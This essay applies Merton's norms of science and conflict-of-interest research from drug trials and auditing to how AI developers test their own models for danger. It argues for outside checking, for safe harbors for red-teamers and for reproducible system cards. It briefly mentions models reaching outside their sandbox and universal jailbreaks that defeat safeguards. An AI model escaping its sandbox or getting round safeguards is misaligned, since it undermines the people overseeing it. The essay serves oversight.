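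AI researchers have measured how much prompts, scoring rules and repeated submissions can change a score, but not how much developers' interests change scores on average, and especially not on tests of how dangerous a model is. Estimates of that kind come from other industries.

### Drug companies' trials

Medicine has much better data, because researchers have disclosed who paid for thousands of trials. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

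Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of 100 independent studies favored a product, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would too. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the 1.27 figure and low for the 1.34 figure.

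Sponsored trials were about as good as others at random assignment and better at blinding (keeping participants or researchers from knowing who received which treatment), so sloppy methods don't explain the gap. But the sponsored trials' written conclusions agreed with their results less often. Cochrane's reviewers inferred that sponsorship introduces a bias that standard quality checks miss. Part of the gap could have a more innocent cause, since companies may mostly pay for trials of products they have good reason to expect will work. The review compared existing studies and could not assign sponsors at random, so it can't fully separate the two explanations.

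More recently, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* also found that results favored the sponsor's product in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. All of these trials had some industry money, so the comparison probably understates the difference that fully independent funding would make. Trials that made their full protocol available favored the sponsor about as often as those that didn't. This suggests that more detailed system cards may not be enough to correct for a conflict of interest, but few trials withheld their protocols, so the comparison is imprecise.

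The drug evidence is weakest on harms, which matter most for AI safety. Testing a model for danger is more like studying a drug's side effects than its benefits, and the Cochrane review had only four papers on harms. Its estimate for harms was compatible with a large effect of sponsorship or none. The drug evidence therefore gives good reason to suspect that developers overstate how useful their models are, but the idea that they understate danger to a similar degree rests more on reasoning about incentives than on data.

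### Auditors who believe their own judgments

Drug trials show that sponsorship is correlated with results, but they don't show what researchers are thinking. Studies of financial auditors help explain that. An auditor checks a company's accounts for investors, but as *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* in MIT Sloan Management Review pointed out, the company hires and pays the auditor and can fire it. After the energy company Enron collapsed, many people asked how its auditor, Arthur Andersen, could have approved its accounts.

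In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argue that deliberate corruption is probably the exception and unconscious bias is far more common. They describe a gradual process they call moral seduction. An auditor might let a borderline practice pass in the first year. Objecting in the second year would mean admitting a mistake, so the auditor accepts something slightly worse, and within a few years the auditor and the client are hiding their past decisions together. The auditor also scrutinizes unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence, much like a testing team that looks for bugs only when a score is disappointing.

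People also find it easier to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, according to research that Moore and colleagues review. An outside expert who comments on a developer's own risk report is in a similar position. However, their 2006 paper presents a theory supported by earlier studies, and they acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether lucrative consulting work biases audits.

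In an experiment reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, three of the same researchers (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) later gave 139 professional auditors five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules were ambiguous. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The difference was barely statistically significant, and a similar difference in the auditors' own valuations was not significant. Still, the only pressure on the auditors was a sentence saying whom they worked for, and the consent form had warned them that the study was about bias.

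A second experiment tested whether people know when they are biased. Volunteers acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company, then privately estimated its value. They earned extra pay for coming close to a panel of experts' estimate, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents averaged $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million, even though the bias could cost them money. The agents admitted to some bias but greatly underestimated it. Those with a direct stake in the price were not significantly more biased than those on a flat fee.

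If the same is true of AI testing, removing employees' shares or paying an outside tester a flat fee would not be enough to make their judgment impartial. A tester's sincere belief that they are objective would also be weak evidence that they are. But the second experiment had only 56 agents, most of them young adults recruited near two universities, and neither experiment involved testing AI models. Many AI tests also produce a score automatically, which leaves less to the tester's judgment than valuing a company does. Bias would have the most influence on how hard testers try, when they stop, and how they interpret an ambiguous score.

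### Why developers publish bad news

Developers' system cards include much that a purely self-serving company would leave out. OpenAI treated Astra as High risk in biology although the evidence was mixed, and it questioned the model's perfect score on a hacking benchmark. Anthropic reported how often its models reached outside their sandbox and, in its risk report, disclosed the gap in its biological safeguards.

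These disclosures are good evidence that commercial interest doesn't fully determine what companies report. Many people at these companies care about safety, and candor also benefits the companies, since users may discover a flaw anyway and a company that admits failures is more believable when it reports success. But we can't tell from the disclosures how much bad news went unpublished. Drug companies also publish unfavorable results. About 11% of the industry-funded trials in the 2019–2022 study did not favor the sponsor, and few people would take that as proof that sponsorship has no effect.

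In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that alarming findings about what a model can do also benefit its developer. A report that a model can scheme or plan makes the company appear to be on its way to human-level AI, and a model that is dangerous at hacking is presumably also good at programming. Leicht thinks developers can promote such findings by choosing what access to give evaluators and what to feature in their system cards. Outside evaluators have a similar incentive, because dramatic results bring them attention.

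This means a developer doesn't always want a low score on a test of danger. Leicht was writing when OpenAI's o1 was a current model and alarming results rarely affected a release, so a frightening anecdote did a company little harm. A score that crosses a threshold can do more harm, because the safeguards that follow may slow the model down or block paying customers' legitimate work. The pressure to find a low score is therefore probably strongest near thresholds that trigger obligations, while elsewhere a developer may be happy to look a little dangerous. Leicht argues from incentives and offers no measurements, so how often this happens is unknown. But the argument does mean that when a company tests its own model, readers can't tell whether to adjust the score up or down unless they know how a high score would have hurt or helped the company.

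## What Merton meant by disinterestedness, and what his critics found

Scientists have conflicts of interest too. A physicist who has spent twenty years on a theory wants it to be true, and her career may depend on it. Yet physics has produced a great deal of knowledge that people with no stake in it can rely on. In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton offered an explanation that does not assume scientists are better people than anyone else. If he was right, people with a stake in the results can still produce reliable knowledge, but only under certain conditions.

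### Merton's essay

Merton (1942) wrote *The Normative Structure of Science* in response to attacks on science. Nazi writers were contrasting what they called the pragmatic science of "Aryans" with the dogmatic science of everyone else, and Merton feared that local anti-intellectualism would spread. Scientists who had taken public support for granted now had to explain what they did and what they needed from society. Merton provisionally argued that science develops most fully in a democracy, because democratic values fit its own, though he acknowledged that the Medicis and several kings had also supported science.

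Merton saw science as an institution with one goal, to extend certified knowledge. By this he meant statements about regularities in the world that are logically consistent and confirmed by evidence, so that they work as predictions. He left scientific methods mostly to others and asked which shared values protect those methods. Nobody had written these values down as a code, so he inferred them from scientists' habits, their writings about the scientific spirit, and what made them indignant.

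Merton counted some violations of a norm as evidence for it, because they provoked indignation. In the First World War, scientists on each side accused the other's of nationalist bias and dishonesty. Merton argued that they were behaving badly, but that the accusation made sense only if everyone agreed that nationalism had no place in judging science. This is a fair point, but it makes his norms hard to refute, since both obedience and condemned disobedience support them.

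He identified four norms. One, universalism, means judging a claim by impersonal criteria settled in advance, regardless of who makes it. The Nuremberg laws could not invalidate the Haber process, a way of making ammonia invented by a German chemist of Jewish descent. Universalism also means that anyone competent should be able to become a scientist. When the Royal Society seemed reluctant to admit John Graunt, a tradesman who studied population statistics, Charles II told it to admit any more such tradesmen it could find.

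Merton called the second norm "communism", and later writers often call it communality. Discoveries belong to the whole scientific community, and the discoverer gets only recognition. Scientists fight bitterly over who published first because recognition depends on it. Secrecy violates the norm even when the motive is innocent, as with Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century chemist and physicist who left important discoveries unpublished. Merton saw that this norm conflicts with patents and commercial secrecy, and he quoted an American court's ruling that an inventor may withhold an invention from the public.

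Organized skepticism requires scientists to suspend judgment on a claim until they have examined it against evidence and logic. It applies even to subjects that churches, governments or businesses would prefer people not to question, so it often causes conflict with them. The remaining norm, disinterestedness, is the one readers most often misunderstand.

### Control of motives

In Merton's sense, disinterestedness exists when an institution makes honest work the best way for scientists to get what they want, even if that is fame, money or revenge on a rival. This differs from everyday English, in which a disinterested person has nothing to gain. Merton wrote that people had credited scientists with a passion for knowledge, idle curiosity and concern for humanity, but that the search for special motives was a mistake. He thought scientists were set apart by "a distinctive pattern of institutional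 control of a wide range of motives."

Merton's evidence was what he called the virtual absence of fraud in science. He thought scrutiny by other experts, which he compared to rigorous policing, explained this better than scientists' personal integrity did. Some people credited integrity, but he knew of no satisfactory evidence that scientists were unusually honest. Most scientists also absorb the norm during training and feel bad when they break it, so they usually have both moral and self-interested reasons to follow it.

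Merton did not list the conditions under which this control works, but his argument relies on four.

The first is that other people can check the results. This depends partly on communism, because nobody can check a result that its discoverer keeps secret. Checking also takes expertise, and often equipment and time. The people who have these need a reason to check. Merton says least about this, and he mentions competition mainly as a temptation to cheat, but competition also rewards a scientist who finds a rival's mistake. Finally, scientists who are caught cheating must lose something they value. In Merton's account they do, because recognition from colleagues is all that a scientist earns from a discovery, and colleagues can withdraw it.

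Meeting each condition halfway isn't enough. Suppose a scientist gains 10 points by exaggerating a result and loses 50 if caught. On average, the scientist gains from exaggerating unless the chance of getting caught is above 20%. Suppose also that half of all results are checkable, that qualified people have the means to check half of those, and that they check half of the ones they can. They will check only 12.5% of results, so the scientist gains from exaggerating even if every check succeeds. If they checked everything they could, the figure would be 25%, and the scientist would do better to be honest.

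Punishment can't deter a bias that people don't know they have, like that of the agents in the company-valuation experiment. Checking still helps, because a colleague who repeats the work can find an honest mistake as easily as a lie. So on Merton's account, checking matters more than punishment when most errors are honest.

The weakest part of the argument is its evidence. Merton gave no count of frauds, in science or anywhere else, and a low number of known frauds could mean either that scientists rarely cheat or that they rarely get caught.

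### When the audience is the public

Merton also described how the control breaks down. Doctors and lawyers can exploit their clients' ignorance and trust because clients usually can't judge their work. Scientists mostly write for other scientists, who can judge their work. But Merton argued that the more scientists address mainly the public, the stronger their incentives to evade the norms become. Once qualified peers lose effective control, experts start to abuse their authority and pseudo-sciences appear.

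He thought the success of science made this worse. People who can't follow a physics paper can see that a radio works, so they come to trust scientists in general. Others can then exploit that trust by calling their own claims scientific. To a reader without training, a dictator's "scientific" pronouncement about race looks much like a newspaper report about the expanding universe, and it may be easier to believe because it fits existing prejudices.

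This passage limits the scope of Merton's theory, which gives no reason to trust a claim merely because a trained scientist made it. A chemist who has always been scrupulous in journal articles faces different incentives when she writes an advertisement, or when she works for an AI developer and writes a system card for customers and governments. Under the theory, trust in a claim depends on whether qualified outsiders can and will check it.

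### The Moon scientists and their pet theories

The Apollo missions were a good opportunity to see how scientists behave when new evidence arrives. Ian Mitroff, then at the University of Pittsburgh, followed 42 prominent scientists who studied the lunar rocks, and published the results as *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974). According to his earlier report on the project, *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*, he interviewed each scientist four times over three years, between missions, and asked which colleagues were most likely to cling to their theories about the Moon whatever the rocks showed.

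Three names came up repeatedly. When Mitroff asked the scientists to rate these three men on ten scales, they described them as biased and rigid, but also as brilliant and highly creative. Their colleagues considered them among the most outstanding scientists in the program, but saw virtually no change in their positions on the hypotheses they were known for, even as successive missions brought back rocks. The three men also attracted a good deal of envy and hostility, so they may have been more flexible than their colleagues thought.

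Almost everyone Mitroff interviewed laughed at the idea of the dispassionate scientist. One told him, "The disinterested scientist is a myth." Several thought bias was useful, because nobody would struggle to get data from the Moon without a strong commitment to an idea, and because somebody had to argue each side. They still distinguished firmly between bias and cheating. One said reputable scientists don't consciously falsify evidence but do unconsciously give less weight to data that goes against them. Mitroff conceded that many of these defenses of bias might be rationalizations.

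Mitroff concluded that each of Merton's norms has an opposing counter-norm, which scientists also defend as good for science. The British sociologist Michael Mulkay summarizes several in *Norms and ideology in science* (1976). Particularism, the counter-norm to universalism, means judging the scientist as well as the claim. Lunar scientists regularly picked out papers by colleagues they trusted and skipped the rest, which saved time. Secrecy, the counter-norm to communism, lets researchers make sure of a result before a rival can claim it. Commitment is the counter-norm to emotional neutrality, which other sociologists had added to Merton's list. Mitroff argued that science needs both the norms and the counter-norms.

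The scientist who called disinterestedness a myth was using the everyday sense of the word. Merton had already denied that scientists lack interests, so the interviews don't contradict him on that point. They also provide a reason for scientists to check each other's work, which his essay lacked. Mitroff's scientists were eager to disprove their opponents' theories, though not their own, and a rival who wants a theory to be wrong may check it more thoroughly than someone who doesn't care.

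Particularism and secrecy are bigger problems for Merton. If scientists mainly read people they trust, a trusted colleague's mistake can go uncorrected for a long time. Secrecy delays or prevents checking.

Merton had suggested that institutions contain conflicting pairs of norms, so he could accept part of Mitroff's criticism. But according to Stehr (1978), in *The Ethos of Science Revisited*, Merton complained in 1976 that Mitroff exaggerated the subjective side of science and neglected how it interacts with the objective side. Stehr also quotes Mitroff's own qualification that Merton's norms seem to dominate when a problem is well structured, and the counter-norms when it is not. Lunar science was then poorly structured. One interviewee pointed out that theorists outnumbered experimenters because, until shortly before, nobody had been able to do experiments on the Moon. AI evaluation is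 probably closer to lunar science in 1969 than to a mature branch of chemistry, because experts still disagree about what to measure.

### Mulkay's charge of ideology

Mulkay went further than Mitroff and argued that neither the norms nor the counter-norms govern science, because scientists aren't rewarded for following either. Research papers are written in an impersonal style, so readers usually can't tell whether the researchers were open-minded or fair. Scientists who refused to use a sound result because they disapproved of its author would only hurt their own work. The research on careers he reviewed found that rewards depend mostly on how good other scientists think the findings are, although scientists at elite universities got extra recognition regardless of quality.

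His best example is the discovery of pulsars, stars that send out regular pulses of radio waves. After radio astronomers at Cambridge announced the discovery in 1968, competitors accused them of keeping it secret for too long and publishing too little data. The Cambridge group replied that they had needed time to check the results, that a research student deserved credit for her first achievement, and that the press might have misrepresented the discovery. Some denied any delay. Each side appealed to whichever respectable principle suited it. Six years later, two members of the Cambridge group won a Nobel Prize, partly for this discovery.

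Mulkay concluded that the norms are a vocabulary that scientists use to justify themselves. He called it an ideology because he thought they used the flattering half of the vocabulary with the public, in their own interest. He relied on historical studies of the United States. According to one, American scientists began to argue in the late nineteenth century that outside regulation would disrupt their work and that only they understood the standards for judging it. According to another, scientists in the decades after the Second World War received huge sums from the government, wrote most of the rules for spending the money, and maintained that their internal values made outside surveillance unnecessary.

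That is a good reason to be suspicious when any group of experts cites its professional values to argue against oversight. It shows how people can misuse Merton's norms, but it doesn't show that the norms have no effect. Mulkay also admitted that he had no direct evidence that scientists had created their favorable public image.

His argument about rewards is less damaging to disinterestedness than he thought. If scientists are rewarded only for findings that other scientists can use, even an ambitious and unpleasant researcher has to produce findings that work, which is very close to what Merton meant by controlling motives. This requires the people giving the rewards to be able to tell whether a finding is any good, and to find out before they award prizes and promotions.

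Stehr instead objects that Mulkay considers only the rewards and punishments that come from other people, when people also follow norms they have internalized. Merton had said that both influence scientists. The disagreement is partly factual, and surveys can help with that part.

### What researchers say in surveys

In surveys, most scientists endorse Merton's norms but doubt that their colleagues live up to them. *Normative dissonance in science* (2007) reports on 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. On average, they saw other scientists' behavior as closer to the counter-norms than to the norms, and more so in competitive fields. These perceptions probably overstate the problem, since people may hear more about their colleagues' worst behavior than about their ordinary behavior.

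Anderson, Ronning and colleagues (2010) later used focus groups and a national survey to measure support for the norms and the counter-norms, in *Extending the Mertonian Norms*. According to Bray and von Storch (2014), in *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists*, the scientists supported the counter-norms much less than the norms. This is hard to reconcile with Mitroff's interviews, in which scientists defended the counter-norms as good for science, although people may answer differently in a long interview than on a survey.

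Bray and von Storch surveyed climate scientists. Most respondents agreed that scientists must publish findings that contradict their beliefs, and most said they tried to keep their values out of their work. They were much more divided about whether it was acceptable to keep early findings secret to secure credit. Only 286 people replied, about 7% of those with working addresses, and they may have cared more about the subject than those who didn't reply.

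The largest survey is Brooker and Allum's *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture* (2024), which analyzes answers from 39,699 researchers, mostly in Europe. Small majorities supported communism, universalism and organized skepticism. Support for disinterestedness was weaker. A small majority accepted that researchers should change their interests to get funding, and a larger majority thought that personal beliefs should influence intellectual work at least sometimes.

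Brooker and Allum also asked how often respondents had engaged in eight questionable practices in the past three years, such as leaving out findings that contradicted their theories or failing to disclose a conflict of interest. Respondents whose commitment to the norms was one standard deviation higher scored 0.15 standard deviations lower on these practices. The relationship held after Brooker and Allum accounted for career stage, field, type of employer and several features of the workplace. This is some evidence against Mulkay's view that the norms are mostly rhetoric. But the correlation is modest, both measures are self-reported, and people who have engaged in these practices may be less inclined to endorse the norms.

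Differences between organizations explained less than 1% of the variation in questionable practices, and differences between countries explained less than 2%. This doesn't contradict Merton's view that institutions deserve the credit for good behavior, because the institution he meant was science as a whole, with its journals, rivalries and reputations. Nearly all the respondents belonged to that institution, so the survey can't show how scientists would behave without it.

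The questions on disinterestedness have a similar problem. They ask about beliefs and funding, which are matters of motive, whereas Merton was writing about how institutions control motives. Another survey, *Why researchers cut corners*, started with five questions on each of the four norms. A statistical analysis that groups related answers kept ten of the questions, which formed groups for universalism, communism and organized skepticism but not for disinterestedness. This may be because disinterestedness isn't an attitude that individuals hold to varying degrees, but badly worded questions could produce the same result.

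Surveys cast doubt on Merton's confidence that spurious claims are negligible. Brooker and Allum cite one study in which 33% of researchers admitted to misconduct or a questionable practice within three years, and a recent review that put the rate of questionable practices at around 12.5%. Most of this is far less serious than fraud, which was Merton's main subject. But peer scrutiny evidently does not prevent a lot of minor dishonesty, and small choices can change a result, as they can with benchmark scores.

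### Science inside companies

Merton's scientists worked mainly in universities, or at least wrote for people who did. John Ziman, a physicist who later wrote about how science works, thought industrial research followed different principles, which he summed up as PLACE. The work is proprietary, because the company may keep the results, and local, because it deals with particular technical problems more than general understanding. It is authoritarian, because managers have authority over the researchers, and it is commissioned for a practical purpose. The company values the researchers as expert problem-solvers more than as original thinkers.

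Proprietary research is the most obvious difficulty for Merton's mechanism, since outsiders can't check work they can't see. An employee who finds a mistake may also not be free to announce it, because a manager has authority over them. But companies have their own reasons to want accurate results. A drug that doesn't work or a bridge that falls down is expensive, so a company's researchers may check each other carefully in private. This protects the public too if failures are visible and the company pays for them. It helps less when failures are rare or hard to trace, or when they mainly hurt people outside the company.

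PLACE, like Merton's norms, is a simplified model. Bray and von Storch quote Ziman's warning that norms "do not describe realities." For example, many industrial scientists publish, and many academics seek commissioned research.

There is a little evidence on how the two groups behave. In Brooker and Allum's survey, researchers in industry scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher on questionable practices than academics, after accounting for the other factors. The gap is small, and the survey sampled only people who had published journal articles, which leaves out industrial researchers who never publish.

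Michael Gibbons and five colleagues argued in 1994 that the boundary between academic and industrial research was disappearing. In their Mode 1, academics produce knowledge under their own norms and society uses it later. In Mode 2, shifting teams from universities, companies and government work on practical problems from the start. Houssard notes in *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) that they were recommending this change as well as describing it. Mode 2 might seem to make Merton's norm of disinterestedness obsolete, since the people who check a result would often have a stake in its use.

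Critics replied that there was little evidence of such a radical shift. Studies reviewed by Houssard found that outside partners had become much more important, but academics worked hard to protect their autonomy and sometimes used companies' money for purely academic ends. Other scholars proposed a middle position, asymmetrical convergence, in which universities and companies become more alike but companies get most of the benefit. These studies mostly concern fields where universities still have plenty of their own resources, but in AI, companies have the largest models, much of the data and many of the best-known researchers.

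### Academic and industrial AI researchers

Some of those researchers still describe science much as Merton did. In May 2024 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, told Elon Musk on social media that research must be correct and reproducible to count as science, and that this requires publishing it in detail and having reviewers check it. Houssard examined the papers and code of academic and industrial AI researchers to see whether the two groups now work in the same way.

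The data came from Papers with Code, a website that linked AI papers to the software behind them. Houssard selected about 9,250 papers in four areas, including computer vision and language processing, and sorted them by the authors' employers. About 80% came from purely academic teams, 15% from mixed teams and 5% from companies alone. Houssard compared the teams' topics, how often and how quickly their papers moved from a first online version to formal publication, how they wrote and maintained their code, and how much attention the papers and code received.

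Academic teams had formally published 23.2% of their papers, mixed teams 14.3% and companies 4.7%. Papers with an industrial author covered a narrower range of topics and combined them in more conventional ways. Those that were formally published took about 1.2 years to get there, compared with just under one year for academic papers. Companies documented their code better and had more people working on each project, though academics maintained theirs about as well. Academic papers received more citations than purely industrial ones, while industrial code was more popular with programmers.

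Mixed teams did well on both measures, but their choice of topics and publishing habits were closer to those of companies. Houssard concludes that universities and companies still follow distinct norms, and that academics move toward industry's practices mainly when they work with it. That fits asymmetrical convergence better than it fits Mode 2. It doesn't prove that the company partners caused the change, since academics who already like industrial topics may be more likely to seek out such partners.

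The difference in formal publication is the most relevant to Merton, because it suggests that companies release much of their AI research without approval from a journal's reviewers. But the 23.2% for academics looks low for a field that publishes heavily at conferences, so the measure may have missed some reviewed papers. Review is also only one kind of check, since anyone can download and run public code, and the popularity of companies' code means that many people do.

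Houssard inferred norms from what researchers produced and did not ask them what they believed. The study didn't measure whether the researchers' results were correct, whether anyone had tried to reproduce them, or what happened to researchers who got them wrong. It also covered only papers with public code, so it left out work that companies kept private.

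## Merton's four norms applied to the testing of AI models

Few people have applied Merton's norms to AI, and hardly anyone to testing models. *Position* (2024), a paper that criticizes unscientific claims about human-level AI, comes closest. It argues that academics still follow the norms implicitly, for example through double-blind peer review, in which writers and reviewers don't know each other's identities. But it deals with claims about performance, not tests for danger. What each norm would require of a developer must therefore mostly be inferred from Merton's essay, although there is good evidence of what developers do now.

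### Communism and secret tests

Full communism, in Merton's sense, would mean publishing everything another scientist needs to check a result, including the model, test questions, answers and scoring rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on their own servers, so outsiders can only send requests to the models. *Optimists at Heart*, a paper on research into AI for games, argued in 2022 that private laboratories and secrecy were eroding the field's communal spirit.

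Developers have some good reasons to keep a model secret, since anyone who downloads one can try to strip out its safeguards. Outsiders can still check many results without owning the model if they can run it in the right configuration. Access to a model can therefore allow much of the checking that Merton expected publication to allow.

Test questions are a harder case, because publishing them lets models train on the answers. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer is correct, and the method of combining the results into a score. The design is an account of the ability the benchmark should measure, with evidence that its scores measure it.

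The College Board, which runs the SAT college entrance exam in the United States, keeps the exam's current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar approach to testing face recognition software. Any company can submit its software, NIST runs it on images the company has never seen, and everyone can read the results.

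Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards also use secret questions, but the company sells training data to developers. Its customers' models could have an advantage on tasks that resemble that data, even if nobody leaks a question. Researchers can't check whether this happens because they can't see the questions.

AI tests are also harder to keep secret than the SAT. A student forgets most of the exam, but anyone testing a model through its API (the connection that lets other software use the model) has to send every question to the developer. The developer could then store the questions. Truong and colleagues therefore want evaluators to replace their questions regularly and limit how often they use each one.

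Economists have another argument for secrecy. In one economic model that the paper reviews, an evaluator announces two possible ways of weighting several measures but doesn't reveal which will apply. A developer that dislikes risk has to work on all the measures, instead of only the one that counts most. Results like this depend on the assumptions, and openness can be better if developers respond to a published test by truly improving their models.

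The proposal is least convincing on scoring rules. Truong and colleagues would hide a test's content, in which they include the rule for judging answers, but they also say a transparent benchmark should disclose its scoring criteria. They worry that developers will optimize for a known rule, and that is a real problem on Chatbot Arena. For tests of dangerous capabilities, though, disclosure seems more important. Whether OpenAI's Astra passed the test of tacit laboratory knowledge depended on how refusals were counted, so readers couldn't have interpreted the score without knowing the rule.

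Some researchers reject the compromise and want evaluators to publish everything and keep writing new tests, because hidden material favors whoever has privileged access to it. They have a point, but it matters a great deal who can't see the material. If a test is hidden only from developers, qualified outsiders can still find its mistakes. FrontierMath began with almost the opposite arrangement, since OpenAI could see most of the answers while outside researchers could not inspect the problems, many of which had errors. An evaluator could also publish its questions once they became too easy to be useful, unless the questions would help someone build a weapon.

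### Universalism and the developer's own yardstick

Merton's universalism requires impersonal criteria set before anyone knows the result. Developers write thresholds in advance, but some of these thresholds, such as Anthropic's for new biological weapons, leave a lot to interpretation. OpenAI's 31% threshold on the virology test is closer to the norm, since anyone can see whether a model exceeded it.

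However, a threshold that a company fixes in advance can turn out to be badly chosen. Current models score so far above 31% that this threshold no longer distinguishes between them. A rule against ever changing thresholds would prevent developers from correcting such mistakes. A reasonable way to apply the norm would be to let a developer change a threshold only before it has the new model's results, or else require it to report the verdict under both the old and new thresholds.

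Common standards would be more impersonal than each company's own. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If it works as a standards body should, no single company could adjust a criterion to suit its latest model. But the three companies would be writing rules that their smaller competitors might have to follow. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, has complained that the leading developers' calls for stricter safety could help them preserve their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), though Cohere has a commercial interest in making that argument.

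Universalism also means that a finding should count equally whoever makes it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes a different practice at Google DeepMind. The company paid outside testers, who chose their own methods and gave it their analyses and raw data. Its own staff then used the company's framework to rate how severe the problems were, and wrote the reports. Having one group rate everything may make the ratings more consistent, but outsiders could also rate the same outputs on the same scale, and the company could publish any disagreements.

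Access to models is unequal too. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four evaluators access to resources such as source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A researcher without such an agreement can test only the public product, even with an equally good idea for a test. No company can open its source code to everyone who asks, so it has to select evaluators. Merton thought science should be open to anyone competent, and a developer could come closer to this norm by publishing the qualifications it requires and considering any team that meets them.

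### Disinterestedness and the readers of system cards

*Position* describes disinterestedness as having no self-interested motives, and *Optimists at Heart* describes it as working for the benefit of science rather than for personal gain. No developer is disinterested by either definition, but neither are most scientists. Merton's own definition is more useful here because it concerns things a company can change, namely whether qualified people can check what it publishes and whether it loses anything if they find that it was wrong.

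Experts such as Zvi Mowshowitz read system cards closely and object to weak arguments. Customers, journalists and legislators also rely on the cards, but most of them can't judge the technical claims. Even the experts can rarely check a result. Mowshowitz can dispute Anthropic's reasoning about biological weapons, but he can't rerun the exercises behind it. Reuel and colleagues found that developers also leave out settings needed to repeat their tests. So although a system card looks more like a journal article, in Merton's terms it is closer to a statement to the public.

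Developers sometimes write for their peers. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a research paper published on November 13, 2026, that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real use. Other researchers can test that argument on any model they can use, but they can't test a system card's claim about an unreleased version that lacks safeguards.

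Penalties are also uneven. A developer that exaggerates its model's abilities may be embarrassed when customers try the model, as Meta was with Llama 4, but one that underestimates a danger may never hear about it, because few outsiders can run the model with its safeguards off.

The public needs a document it can understand, not just one written for specialists, because it has the most at stake if a model is dangerous. Drug companies serve both audiences by giving regulators the trial data and patients a leaflet. Developers could likewise publish a readable system card and give qualified outsiders the means to check it.

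### What it takes to repeat a test

Organized skepticism requires people to try to prove a result wrong, and the most direct way is to repeat the test. To repeat a test of an AI model, they need the same version, settings and access as the original testers.

To repeat a test, an outsider needs to know which version of the model was tested. Developers test several snapshots during training and may update a model after its release, so two people who tested "the same model" may have tested different versions. The outsider also needs to know the settings, which include the prompts, the tools, the amount of reasoning, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. Finally, the outsider needs the same kind of access as the original tester, because some tests work only if the developer turns off its filters or lets the tester read the model's private reasoning.

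Even a perfect repetition of a test won't give the same number, because models answer differently each time. If a model misbehaves 9% of the time, 100 runs will usually produce 4 to 15 cases. When an outsider gets a result well outside that range, either the original result was wrong or something differed between the two tests. The developer can always blame a difference in the setup, and the outsider can't rule that out without the details of the original test.

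Repeating a test exactly can catch mistakes in how it was run or reported, but not a bad design or weak elicitation. To find those, skeptics have to test the model differently. Uninvited evaluators can do this on public models if the developer allows it.

### Protecting and rewarding uninvited testers

Developers' terms of service often don't let outside researchers test models for safety. Checking whether a model will help someone make a bomb usually means asking it for that help, which looks the same as misuse. A researcher who does this may lose their account or face legal action.

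*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes two voluntary commitments by developers. A legal safe harbor would protect researchers who act in good faith and follow security experts' existing practices for disclosing vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbor would stop developers from closing those researchers' accounts.

The proposal's most important condition is about who decides what counts as good faith. When the paper appeared, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves. That is weak protection, because the researchers who need it most are the ones whose findings will embarrass the company. Someone else could decide, but the company would need a chance to object, since criminals can also claim to be doing research.

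Shayne Longpre, a PhD student at MIT, argues in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (2025) that developers need outside help with evaluation. Longpre praised the companies' internal teams but estimated that about a billion people were using AI systems in dozens of languages, and said the teams probably couldn't speak all of them.

Security researchers who find a conventional software bug usually have legal protection, a place to report it and a chance of payment. Google paid them $12 million in one year. In April 2025, Longpre said that people who found other kinds of flaws in AI systems had almost none of this, although OpenAI and Anthropic had started small reward programs. They typically kept quiet, emailed one company, or posted the flaw on social media before someone else could.

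Longpre proposes a standard form for reporting a flaw and the details needed to reproduce it, and a system that sends the report to everyone affected. This would be especially helpful with a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets around the safeguards of many models. A researcher who emailed only OpenAI about one would leave Anthropic, Google and Meta unaware of it.

Rewards would also give people a reason to check, something Merton says little about in his essay. But flaw reports are better for showing that a problem exists than for measuring how common it is, and the absence of reports is poor evidence that a model is safe. A safe harbor also would not give anyone access to the unreleased models or private reasoning that some tests require.

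### Can rival developers be the skeptics?

Rival developers have the expertise and computing power to test each other's models, and they stand to gain from finding faults. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* reports that Elon Musk proposed in July 2026 that they review each other's models before release. Musk repeated the proposal in September and extended it to three or four Chinese companies. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that, by Musk's own account, the rivals of his company, xAI, had not agreed.

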